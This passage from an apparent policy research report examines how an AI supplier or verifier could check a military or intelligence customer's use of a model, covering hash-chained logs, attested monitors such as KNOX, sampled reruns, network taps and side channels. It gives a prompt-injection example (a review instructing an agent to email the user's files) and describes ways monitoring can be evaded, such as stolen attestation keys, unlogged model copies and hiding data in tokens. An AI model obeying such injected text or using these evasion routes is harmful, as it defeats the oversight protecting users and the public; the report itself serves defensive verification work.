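A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each new hash combines the new entry with the hash of everything before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. A toy version of the hash starts at 1 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the log contains the entries 120, 45 and 310.

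| Step | Original log | Second entry changed to 46 | Second entry deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 120 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| After the second entry | 934 | 935 | – |
| After 310 | 848 | 855 | 199 |

A verifier who wrote down 848 at the time would notice either change. Because the hash in this example has only three digits, the customer could easily find other entries that end in 848. A real hash has far too many possible values for that.

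Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, write the rule as

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

Here H is the hash function, m_i is the hash of entry i, seq_i is the entry's position in the log, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The value c_i is the state of the chain after that entry.

The chain alone does not prevent forgery, because anyone can invent a log and compute a consistent chain for it. The latest value has to leave the customer's control before the customer has a reason to change the log. An agency could send the verifier this value every night, as a short string that reveals nothing readable about the requests. If officials decided in March to remove a project from January's log, they would need new entries that still produced the values the verifier had already received. They could still alter a day's entries before that night's message, so more frequent messages would give better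 protection.

Shiina and colleagues describe two other tricks. The operator of a log can show different histories to different readers (a split view) or show everyone an old version that lacks the latest entries (a rollback). Readers can catch a split view by comparing what they received, but a classified network may have only one outside reader, who would have no other copy to compare against.

Shiina and colleagues' own system, CORDE, instead keeps the log in a second trusted execution environment, which generates a signing key that never leaves it. The AI service can write only to the log that holds that key, and readers can check that the log they are shown holds the same key. Before any of a user's data leaves the protected area, CORDE records its exact contents, the recipient and the reason for sending it. This recording added 0.44% to the time taken on a set of agent tasks with frequent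 calls to outside services.

CORDE was designed to protect users from an AI company, and it could protect a military customer from its supplier in the same way. A record like CORDE's would show the Pentagon's security officers exactly what OpenAI's safety stack had sent out. But CORDE reveals a leak only after it happens, which may be too late for a classified secret, so the officers would probably also want to approve each message before it is sent.

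### KNOX

Duddu and colleagues combined attestation with a hash chain in KNOX, a prototype published in October 2026. They built it for the regulatory sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The regulator wants trustworthy evidence of what the system did, but the company doesn't want to hand over the model.

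Before an AI agent starts a task in KNOX, a planning model reads the user's prompt and lists the tool calls it expects, along with the rules that apply. A monitor inside the trusted execution environment checks each call against this list before it runs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. If the agent tries to send the email, the monitor blocks it because it does not match the list, and records the attempt.

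Every call and every decision goes into a hash chain, and at the end the processor signs the final value. From the signed record a regulator can verify:

- that the list of permitted calls came from the user's prompt and that nobody swapped it for a looser one;
- that each answer came from a model with the stated weights;
- that the monitor checked each call before it ran;
- that nobody removed, altered or reordered an entry afterwards.

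In tests with Intel processors and an Nvidia H100, KNOX added at most 0.42% to the running time with all the checks switched on. The hardware signature took 3 to 5 milliseconds however long the task was, because one signature covers the whole chain. The trusted execution environment itself causes a further slowdown, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7%, citing earlier benchmarks. The tools in the KNOX tests were stand-ins that returned placeholder answers.

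These percentages appear to leave out the part of a compliance check that takes the most computation. KNOX checks most of its rules just by comparing hashes, but for privacy law it uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure is legal. The measurements seem to count that model's running time as part of the ordinary task. If an agency had a model read every request, the overhead would probably be much more than 1%.

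The judge also made mistakes. It examined disclosures by three agent models under European privacy law and American health-privacy law. It caught every illegal disclosure by two of them but missed 18% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of the legal ones. KNOX attests the wrong answers just as it attests the correct ones. A false-alarm rate of 4% would produce 400,000 false alarms in ten million requests.

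KNOX would need changes before an intelligence agency could use it. It hides the model's weights from the regulator, but the record it hands over lists the agent's tool calls, including details such as email recipients. In classified work, this record would have to stay on the classified network, and a second attested program could compute totals from it. KNOX also loses the record of a task in progress, and any evidence produced so far, if the operator pauses or kills the process, so an operator could hide an embarrassing task by stopping it before it finishes.

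### What the AI companies offer

A military customer is more likely to accept this technology if suppliers already sell it to banks and hospitals. Confidential inference means running a model inside a trusted execution environment so that the company operating the service cannot read the prompts or answers. Ansari writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has documented it, but Bicakci writes that Anthropic has published a technical approach.

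Both are right, because they mean different things by documentation. Anthropic did publish a post on confidential inference, with a report written with the security company Pattern Labs. Its reasons for adopting the method were to protect the model's weights from theft and to prove that user data stays private. But *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open system of the same kind, describes that report as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. Ansari was looking in the companies' product documentation, as it stood on 22 May 2026, for a feature customers could use, and Anthropic had not documented confidential inference as one.

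In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related conversations. According to OpenAI, the content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only limited safety signals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic addressed the same problem by requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reported that on 25 November OpenAI's chief executive announced a pilot of confidential inference with a small group of customers.

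Private Safety Processing looks a lot like the scheme a classified network would need, since software reads the content on the customer's side and sends out a narrow signal. But a bank wants proof that OpenAI cannot read its files, while someone checking a military customer would want proof that the customer had not tampered with the safety software or given it a falsified record.

The hardware may also reach classified data centres because suppliers want to protect their models. A supplier that installs its model on someone else's machines worries about theft of the weights, and a trusted execution environment helps protect them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. Several of the authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern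 Labs), which sells security services to AI companies. If a supplier insisted on this hardware to protect its model, adding a compliance program would be a much smaller request.

### Sealed surveillance orders

Courts have a similar problem with secrecy, and one proposed solution does not depend on trusted hardware. American judges seal many electronic surveillance orders, so the public cannot read them, and often bar the technology company involved from telling the person under surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system that would let judges, investigators and companies show that they had followed the rules without revealing the orders.

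The judge first commits to a document by adding a long random number to it, computing the hash of the result and publishing the hash. Nobody can work out the document from the hash. Without the random number, a suspect could hash a guess, such as an order naming himself, and see whether it matched. Publishing the hash also prevents the judge from later passing off a different document as the original.

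Investigators and companies publish commitments to their own actions in the same way. They then use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a company might prove that its actions were consistent with the judge's order without showing the public either one.

The system computes statistics using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their figures. Suppose three units of an agency have 4, 0 and 7 jobs that lacked a legal authority, and want to publish only the total. Each unit splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it when only the last two digits of the sum are kept, and sends one number to each of three servers.

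| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 31 | 58 | 15 | 04 |
| Unit B | 72 | 11 | 17 | 00 |
| Unit C | 40 | 96 | 71 | 07 |
| Server's total | 43 | 65 | 03 | 11 |

The servers publish their totals, which add up to 11. The servers' numbers don't reveal how many jobs any unit had unless all three servers pool them.

Joint calculations become slow when many parties must exchange messages. A thousand judges would form almost 500,000 pairs, so Frankle and colleagues had the twelve regional circuits run the servers for the judges, which reduced the number of pairs to 66. They found that the joint calculations and the proofs ran efficiently at the scale of the federal court system. One reason is that the proofs concerned short records, such as orders and responses, rather than the workings of a large language model. The courts do not appear to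 have adopted the system.

If some secret programmes in a ministry will not show their figures even to headquarters, the method could let each one contribute to a total without revealing its share. The programmes could still lie about their figures. Lies are easier to detect in the courts, where a judge, an investigator and a company each hold a record of the same order, so a lie by one may contradict the others. An agency that runs its own model on its own servers produces every record itself. But if Amazon runs the data centre and Palantir the platform, each could commit to its own count of requests, and the agency would need their help to falsify the total.

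### Proving the classifier's work

A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the classifier was run correctly. The customer would publish a commitment to each log entry, then prove, for example, that it knows the text behind the commitment and that the agreed classifier labels that text "permitted". The verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the text. The proof would be just as convincing if the customer had built every chip in the machine, because it relies on mathematics and not on a signature from the hardware.

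Such a proof takes a lot of computation, because a language model performs billions of multiplications to produce each word and the proof has to account for all of them. Bicakci calls these proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Ansari found that none of the four large AI providers he examined offered them, and judged that the proofs needed roughly five to ten more years of research.

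Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported one of the faster results in *zkLLM*, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Suppose a proof takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor and an agency sends ten million requests a month. Proving every label would take 2.5 million processor-hours a month, or about 3,400 processors running day and night. Newer methods may be faster, and a smaller classifier would need less work, but the overhead would still be far larger than KNOX's fraction of a percent.

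The verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The customer would first commit to every request and its label, and the verifier would then choose 1,000 of them. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take one processor about ten days. If the customer had falsified 1% of the labels, for example to hide a large surveillance programme, the sample would have about a 0.004% chance of missing all the false labels. But if it had falsified only ten labels out of ten million to hide a few searches, the sample would almost certainly miss them all.

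As another compromise, Bicakci suggests running the language model in a trusted execution environment and using cryptography for smaller steps such as adding up scores. If someone broke the chip's security, the cryptography would still protect the arithmetic but not the model's labels.

### What the verifier still has to trust

Ansari rated three of his twenty methods partly adequate, and none fully adequate, against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The table shows his ratings for the four methods most relevant to an honest report.

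| Method | Readiness | Against a highly capable state running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a trusted execution environment | Two to three years away | Partial |
| Signatures on tool calls and records of an agent's work | In use at two of four providers | Partial |
| A hardware-backed certificate for every answer | Five to ten years away | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's work | Five to ten years away | Inadequate |

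The third method with a partial rating, a limit on the number of requests, does little to prove that a report is honest. Ansari considers signatures on tool calls the most robust of the twenty methods, but a second rater who checked seven of his readiness ratings thought these signatures were one step less ready than he did. Zero-knowledge proofs are rated "inadequate" because nobody sells them yet, not because a state could forge one, so this rating may improve as the technology does.

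Attestation gets only a partial rating because a powerful state might compromise the keys behind it. The verifier has to trust the chip maker, which could certify a fake processor that signs whatever its owner wants. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator are independent and do not collude. This is reasonable for Google and AMD, but less so when the operator is the American government, which can put legal or commercial pressure on an American chip maker. The chip maker would still have a strong reason to refuse to certify a fake, because getting caught would risk its business with every other customer. An agency in another country would worry instead that Washington might have a way into the hardware.

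The customer's physical custody of the machine is probably the more practical weakness. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and cite recent work in which researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to steal secrets. One of these attacks, called TEE.fail, recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. A customer with such a key could sign a statement about a program it had never run. The usual defence is to keep strangers out of the data centre, which doesn't help when the customer being monitored owns it.

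This is less of a problem in a classified cloud, where another company looks after the hardware. Elsewhere, the parties could put the monitoring computer in a sealed cabinet and let a cleared inspector make unannounced checks of the seals. A security officer may find this easier to accept than letting someone read the log, because the inspector would see the cabinet but not its contents.

Better hardware would not make the classifier more accurate. If the classifier mislabels surveillance of Americans as routine translation, the processor will still sign the table with the wrong number in it.

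The input is the hardest thing to trust. A customer could give a trustworthy program a log full of invented requests, and the program would summarise them correctly. Google's system has a milder form of this problem, because its operator could add fake uploads but the noise would still protect the real users. In a compliance report, however, fake requests could replace the real ones.

To prevent this, the model would have to run in a trusted execution environment and add each request to the chain as it answered. KNOX similarly ties each answer to the model's weights and the text the model received. The customer could then no longer invent or edit entries unnoticed, but it could still send its secret work to an unlogged copy of the model.

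## How can an outsider know that no use was left out?

An attestation can show that the agreed program summarised a log, and a hash chain can show that nobody changed the log afterwards, but neither can reveal a request that was never logged. Financial auditors face the same problem with a shop that makes some sales off the books. Every ledger entry they check against receipts may be correct even though sales are missing. To find the gaps, they have to start from a record that the shop did not write, such as a wholesaler's delivery notes, and look for each delivery in the ledger.

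A verifier similarly needs a record of the model's use that the customer does not control. A classified cloud may already have a rough one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists cloud companies' billing and hardware records among the few monitoring methods that are ready to use. If the cloud company's records showed 100 processors working at full load all month, and the agency's log accounted for the work of only 60, the verifier could ask about the other 40. But such records cannot show which requests are missing, and they do not exist for servers the agency runs itself.

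### Fingerprints of the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more detailed record, intended for a treaty under which one state checks what another state's data centres are doing. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI computers. The operator could still do hidden work inside the cluster, but the results would be useless until someone took them out, which would produce a hash that the operator could not explain.

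Requests usually reach a data centre encrypted. The tap would sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts them, before they go to individual servers. It would hash the contents of the packets, the small blocks in which a network carries data. The operator could hide messages in the packets' timing or in header numbers whose values are arbitrary, so the tap would also send packets on at fixed times and overwrite those numbers. In an intelligence agency, the tap would have to sit between the model's servers and all their users, including analysts in the same building.

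Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the operator an identical copy of what is sent. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier uses splitters to check the operator's equipment in the same way. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, so the scheme avoids a weakness of attestation, its dependence on a chip maker.

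The operator stores the text, and the verifier can later pick any hash and ask the operator to show what work produced it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model answers two requests with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends both requests and answers to a verification facility, an isolated set of computers that the verifier trusts but cannot read. The facility runs the requests again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the hash matches, the verifier knows that the cluster did this work, without seeing the text.

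The facility reruns the model because a matching hash shows only that the operator kept the right data. That data could still be the results of another job disguised as an ordinary answer. For a compliance report, the facility would also have to check that the request appears in the log the customer used to compute the report. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover this step, but it only requires looking up a log entry.

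### Exact reruns

Running a model twice can give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. With three digits of precision, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. If a facility has to tolerate such differences, a customer can blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding.

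In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that reruns match the original output to the last bit if the verifier knows the type of chip, the software versions, the model's number format, how the work was split between chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Some routines for compressed models still gave unpredictable results. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same hardware as the customer.

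Exact reruns would also mostly close the largest gap that Cankaya and colleagues found in their own design. If the facility tolerates small differences, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of the model's answers. An operator running 200,000 processors at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An agency whose model writes 5 billion tokens a month could smuggle out only about 60 megabytes a month, but that is enough for tens of thousands of short profiles of people.

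### Secrecy, storage and readiness

A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash all of them and recognise any hash that covers a single token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover fewer than seven tokens of ordinary prose in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. An agency whose model sorts messages by giving one-word answers would need to hash many answers together.

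Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Their estimate is deliberately pessimistic, assuming 200 bytes per token. At that rate, an agency with ten million requests a month and 500-token answers would store about one terabyte of answers a month. A month's hashes, one per request, would take up 320 megabytes, so an officer could carry them out of an air-gapped network on a disk.

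Nobody appears to have built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. But similar parts are already in use. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of network taps that record the precise times of trades. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

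One researcher has also sketched a fuller architecture around such taps. The verification facility would sit inside the operator's own premises with no outside connection, so classified text would never leave the building. Each side would bring its own computers and run the same check, and only a short answer in an agreed format would come out. The verifier could also recheck old traffic with newer software, so a customer whose disguised traffic got past this year's classifier could not be sure it would get past next year's. The architecture is still a working draft, and the researcher considers the problem of secret data centres more political than technical.

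### How many checks are enough?

Rerunning every request would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier would check a random sample. Let p be the share of items in the independent record that are missing from the customer's log, and n the number of items the verifier checks. The chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the traffic is missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that all 300 checks find nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding a gap. This holds whether the agency sent ten million requests or ten billion. The table assumes ten million requests and one hash for each.

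| Share missing | Requests missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 0.03% | 2.6 million |

As with the sampled proofs of labels, 300 checks would probably catch a large hidden programme but not a few hidden searches. Repeating the checks every month would help catch omissions between those sizes. An agency that left out 0.1% of its requests every month would have about a three-in-four chance of passing 300 checks in any one month, but only about a 3% chance of passing them every month for a year. That may be enough to deter what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats only if it is unlikely to get caught.

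An honest agency will also fail some checks, because disks break and software has bugs. If 0.5% of its records were unreadable, a verifier making 300 checks a month would typically find one or two. The parties would need to measure the ordinary failure rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failures. Otherwise the verifier may accuse an honest agency, or a dishonest agency may blame every missing record on a broken disk.

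Only the reruns need sampling. Hashes take little compute to produce and compare, so an attested program inside the network could check all ten million hashes against the log and report how many had no matching entry. This would find even ten missing requests, if the verifier trusted the customer's hardware.

### Power meters

A power meter is easier to install than a network tap and has no access to the text. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computing such a meter could rule out. They compared the hidden work with the declared work the machine could do at full capacity.

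The meter alone could rule out very little. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, researchers calculated that it could in theory miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may run faster than the declared work. In an actual test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

The ceiling fell to 0.059 when the researchers assumed that the verifier had several other kinds of information and that the hidden work was of a particular type. Nobody yet has a practical way to collect some of this information. Even at 0.059, the operator of a machine that could handle ten million requests a month could hide about 590,000 of them, which leaves plenty of room for surveillance. The measurements come from one model of chip, and the researchers did not extend the result to a whole data centre.

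Power meters are much better at detecting training, the process that sets a model's parameters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one graphics processor drew during permitted work, and used software to flag anything different. The software detected all 188 periods of hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but it could fail without warning if the operator had corrupted the original recordings. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a similar idea on simulated readings from a meter for a whole data centre. Large training runs repeat a cycle of calculation and communication about once a second, and the method detected at least 96% of the runs that the operator did not try to hide.

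Metering would be useful for a treaty that limits training, but enforcing a contract that bans surveillance requires distinguishing between two uses of a finished model. The processor does much the same work whether the model is profiling Americans or summarising a repair manual. A meter could still expose a crude omission, such as a log that showed no requests at night while the servers were drawing full power.

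### Counters on the chip

A counter on the chip could measure the amount of work more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor all the data and instructions going to and from the chip and sign statements about them. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key.

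Such a processor could count the chip's operations, and the verifier could compare the count with the log. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 10^20 operations to process 5 billion tokens. If the log contained 5 billion tokens but the chips had performed 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about a sixth of the work would be missing from the log. A real comparison would be less exact, partly because long texts take more operations per token. But the count would include hidden work even if its results never crossed a network tap.

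Ansari classifies on-chip counting as still needing research and found no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are for debugging and software can access them, so he considers them a weak defence against a dishonest operator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

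Checks on a chip's location are closer to general use. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests adding this function through a firmware update. It also notes that a US House committee unanimously approved a bill in March that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

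Many older chips lack the firmware needed for such an update, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). But Nvidia, without waiting for the law, requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 November in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

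Location checks would add little to a compliance report because they do not show what a chip is doing. A chip on an air-gapped network also cannot respond to an outside server, and the address of a classified data centre may be secret.

### Copies and substitutes

Taps, meters and counters cover only the machines they are installed on. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computers out of their design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a verifier could be highly confident about the use of such models only if virtually all the relevant clusters were monitored.

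By a rough calculation, a forbidden use might need only a few processors. Suppose an agency wants profiles of 40,000 people, and for each one the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000, for a total of about 2 billion tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a large cluster produces about 2,000 tokens a second per processor. At that rate, the job would take the equivalent of one processor running for about 12 days. A large model might need several processors, which would finish sooner and still fit in one cabinet.

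A supplier can make it harder to create unlogged copies of its own model. It could encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware running the logging software could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar method to ensure that a model runs only with its safeguards in place. Or the supplier could keep the model in a cloud and run the safety software there itself, as OpenAI says it does. To make an unlogged copy, the customer would then have to break the hardware's protection or steal the weights.

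Showing that no use was left out is harder on edge devices. A computer on a ship could keep its log in sealed memory until the ship returned to port, but a drone may never come back. Petrie and colleagues also consider it very difficult to prevent a military from replacing a drone's monitored chip with an ordinary one when a war starts.

The supplier has no control over a competitor's model, or over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Some of these models do not need AI chips. For example, the version of Gemma that summarises Google's Recorder transcripts runs on ordinary server processors. A model of that size might well be good enough to sort intercepted messages by topic, and a complete register of the world's AI chips would not reveal that use.

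An agency that uses another model breaks no promise to Claude's supplier, so a report on Claude can be complete even if the agency does its surveillance with Gemma. To prevent the surveillance itself, a legislature would have to require records of every model the agency runs, including downloaded ones. An inspector could then look for unregistered models on the agency's computers. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

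### From treaties to contracts

Most of these methods are meant for rival states that have signed an agreement about AI. A supplier's task is easier in some ways. It needs to account for one model, not every chip in a country. It also wrote the software that runs the model, or at least supplied the weights, so it can build in the logging before delivery. Washington and Beijing would not accept a processor from each other, but an American supplier and the Pentagon might both accept a commercial American one. They could then do without some of the splitters and duplicate computers.

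The treaty designs also assume that someone guards the building to keep unmonitored cables or radio links from bypassing the taps. Classified sites already control their cables and restrict radio equipment. But their guards work for the customer, whereas a treaty could give the other state's inspectors access to the site. In a classified cloud, the cloud company could install and maintain the taps, and a cleared auditor could hold the hashes.

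A supplier has a much weaker bargaining position than a state. A state can offer inspections of its own data centres in return and can leave the treaty if the other side refuses. A supplier has no comparable inspections to offer, and its customer can classify the hashes or refuse a clearance to the person meant to check them. If the supplier withdraws, the customer can buy another model.

The assumption about scale applies least well to classified use. Treaty designers worry mainly about training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A state would find it hard to hide a data centre of that size, but an agency could hide one cabinet of servers in almost any building it owns.

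## What would the report reveal about operations?

A table of usage counts can be accurate and complete but still too sensitive to leave a classified network. Even without names or the text that analysts typed, the totals can reveal what an agency is working on. If the agency's questions about one port triple in a week, an enemy who saw the table could infer that the agency has become more interested in that port.

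### The Strava heat map

Strava is an app that records runs and bicycle rides by GPS. In late 2017 the company published a world map on which a route looked brighter the more often people had used it. The map combined more than a billion activities from 2015 to September 2017, according to KQED's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed*, and it named nobody. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a university student in Australia, noticed that the map showed American bases in Syria. Others soon found more military sites, and one analyst used the map to study a missile command centre in Taiwan whose location is supposed to be secret.

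Ruser explained the problem in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*. Nobody could tell which tracks belonged to soldiers where many civilians used Strava, but in a war zone hardly anyone else used it, so a base stood out against a dark background. The brightness of each route also suggested daily routines and which parts of a base held the most people. Removing names did not help, because the tracks still revealed the secret that people were running there.

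The map included routes that only one person had recorded, so a single soldier's patrol path could appear on it, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018). Strava now shows activity in an area only if several people have exercised there, according to Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap could reveal the location of your home*. This hides a lone soldier's route, but a base where 200 people run around the same fence can still appear.

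It is unclear how much harm the map did. Ewan Lawson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in its *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018) that commercial satellite images already showed such places and that Strava merely added to that information. But WFDD, a public radio station, reported that the Pentagon was worried enough that August to ban deployed personnel from using GPS functions unless a commander made an exception.

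Lawson's point also supports the opposite conclusion, because an enemy can combine a harmless-looking total with everything else it knows. According to *How Iran may have used fitness apps, social media & online ads* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that Iran had picked targets at American bases by combining satellite images with data from fitness apps, social media and online advertisements. That data came from individual accounts rather than totals.

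A pause in activity can also be informative. 凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026), a Chinese summary of British reporting, describes an American navy contractor who regularly recorded runs around a base in the Middle East. The runs stopped for two days and then resumed at a local hotel. Six days later, Iran attacked the base and bombed the hotel. A change in routine like this could reveal where people have moved, though the case doesn't prove that Iran had used the contractor's data.

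### When harmless figures become classified

American classification rules address this problem. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the government's general rules for classifying information, and no president appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), defines a compilation as a collection of pre-existing unclassified items.

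Monthly compliance tables could easily reveal more together than each does alone. January's table might show 40,000 translation requests, and an outsider could learn almost nothing from that. But two years of tables might show that translation had doubled in the month before each of three operations that later became public. The next time it doubled, readers would expect a fourth operation. A security officer who approved each table separately could miss this pattern, so someone would have to review each new table together with all the earlier ones and with public news.

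An official would first have to decide that a single table was unclassified, since it comes from a classified log. The supplier can't make that decision or easily challenge it. Section 1.7 forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, but that may not help when a lawful use crosses a supplier's red line.

### Noise hides a person but not an operation

Differential privacy limits how much one person's or record's data can change a published result. This protects the individual contributions to a total, but here the agency wants to hide the total itself, so differential privacy doesn't solve the problem.

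Take an invented agency that normally sends 2,000 requests a week about one region. Before an operation there, the number rises to 12,000. The agency publishes the weekly count with random noise of scale b, which means that the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t/b). If the true count changes by k requests, the probability of publishing any particular result changes by a factor of at most

e^(k/b)

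The closer this factor is to 1, the less a reader can learn about the change.

| Noise scale (b) | Factor for one user's 100 requests | Factor for the rise of 10,000 | Chance of an error above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | about 3 × 10^43 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 90% |

Noise with a scale of 100 hides a user who sent 100 requests quite well, but the operation would still be visible because the published count would jump from about 2,000 to about 12,000.

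With a noise scale of 10,000, the rise is much harder to see. An enemy who expected an operation whenever the published count exceeded 7,000 would be wrong about 30% of the time, in both quiet and busy weeks. But the count would also be nearly useless, and in about four out of ten quiet weeks the agency would publish a negative number of requests. If the extra 10,000 requests had been forbidden surveillance, the noise would have hidden them equally well, because its effect depends on the size of a change and not on the cause.

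The agency can partly avoid this conflict by choosing which counts to publish. Someone checking a ban on domestic surveillance doesn't need to know how many requests concern a foreign region, so the agency could publish only the number of requests that the classifier flagged as domestic surveillance, with much less noise added.

Even this number would reveal a little about permitted work, because some flagged requests are false alarms. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate used in the earlier example, 10,000 extra requests would add about 10 alarms, too few to notice among the agency's usual 10,000 or so a month. But if the extra requests were to translate foreign phone calls, and the classifier mistook 5% of the calls for American ones, they would add 500 alarms. A reader might notice that increase, because it is about five times the usual random variation.

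Reporting over a longer period can also help. Suppose the agency publishes one noisy total a year, and the operation causes two busy weeks that add 20,000 requests. Noise of scale 20,000 hides them just as well as noise of scale 10,000 hid one busy week. A surveillance programme that sent 10,000 requests every week would add 520,000, or 26 times the noise scale, which would be obvious if the count was otherwise stable. This works when operations are short and violations are long. A yearly total would still expose a year-long military campaign, and it would hide a two-week burst of surveillance.

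### Reading a topic from the traffic

An enemy might also learn something by watching the network, without seeing the report. Many services send a model's answer piece by piece as it is generated. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see the size of each packet and the time between packets.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, they estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

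The data don't really support a claim of no false alarms. Even if a classifier had raised none on all 11,700 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, more than nine in ten of the eavesdropper's alarms would be false. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projection cautiously. But a foreign intelligence service would find it easier to watch one military office than to search the whole internet, because a much larger share of the office's conversations would concern subjects of interest. It could also combine evidence from many conversations.

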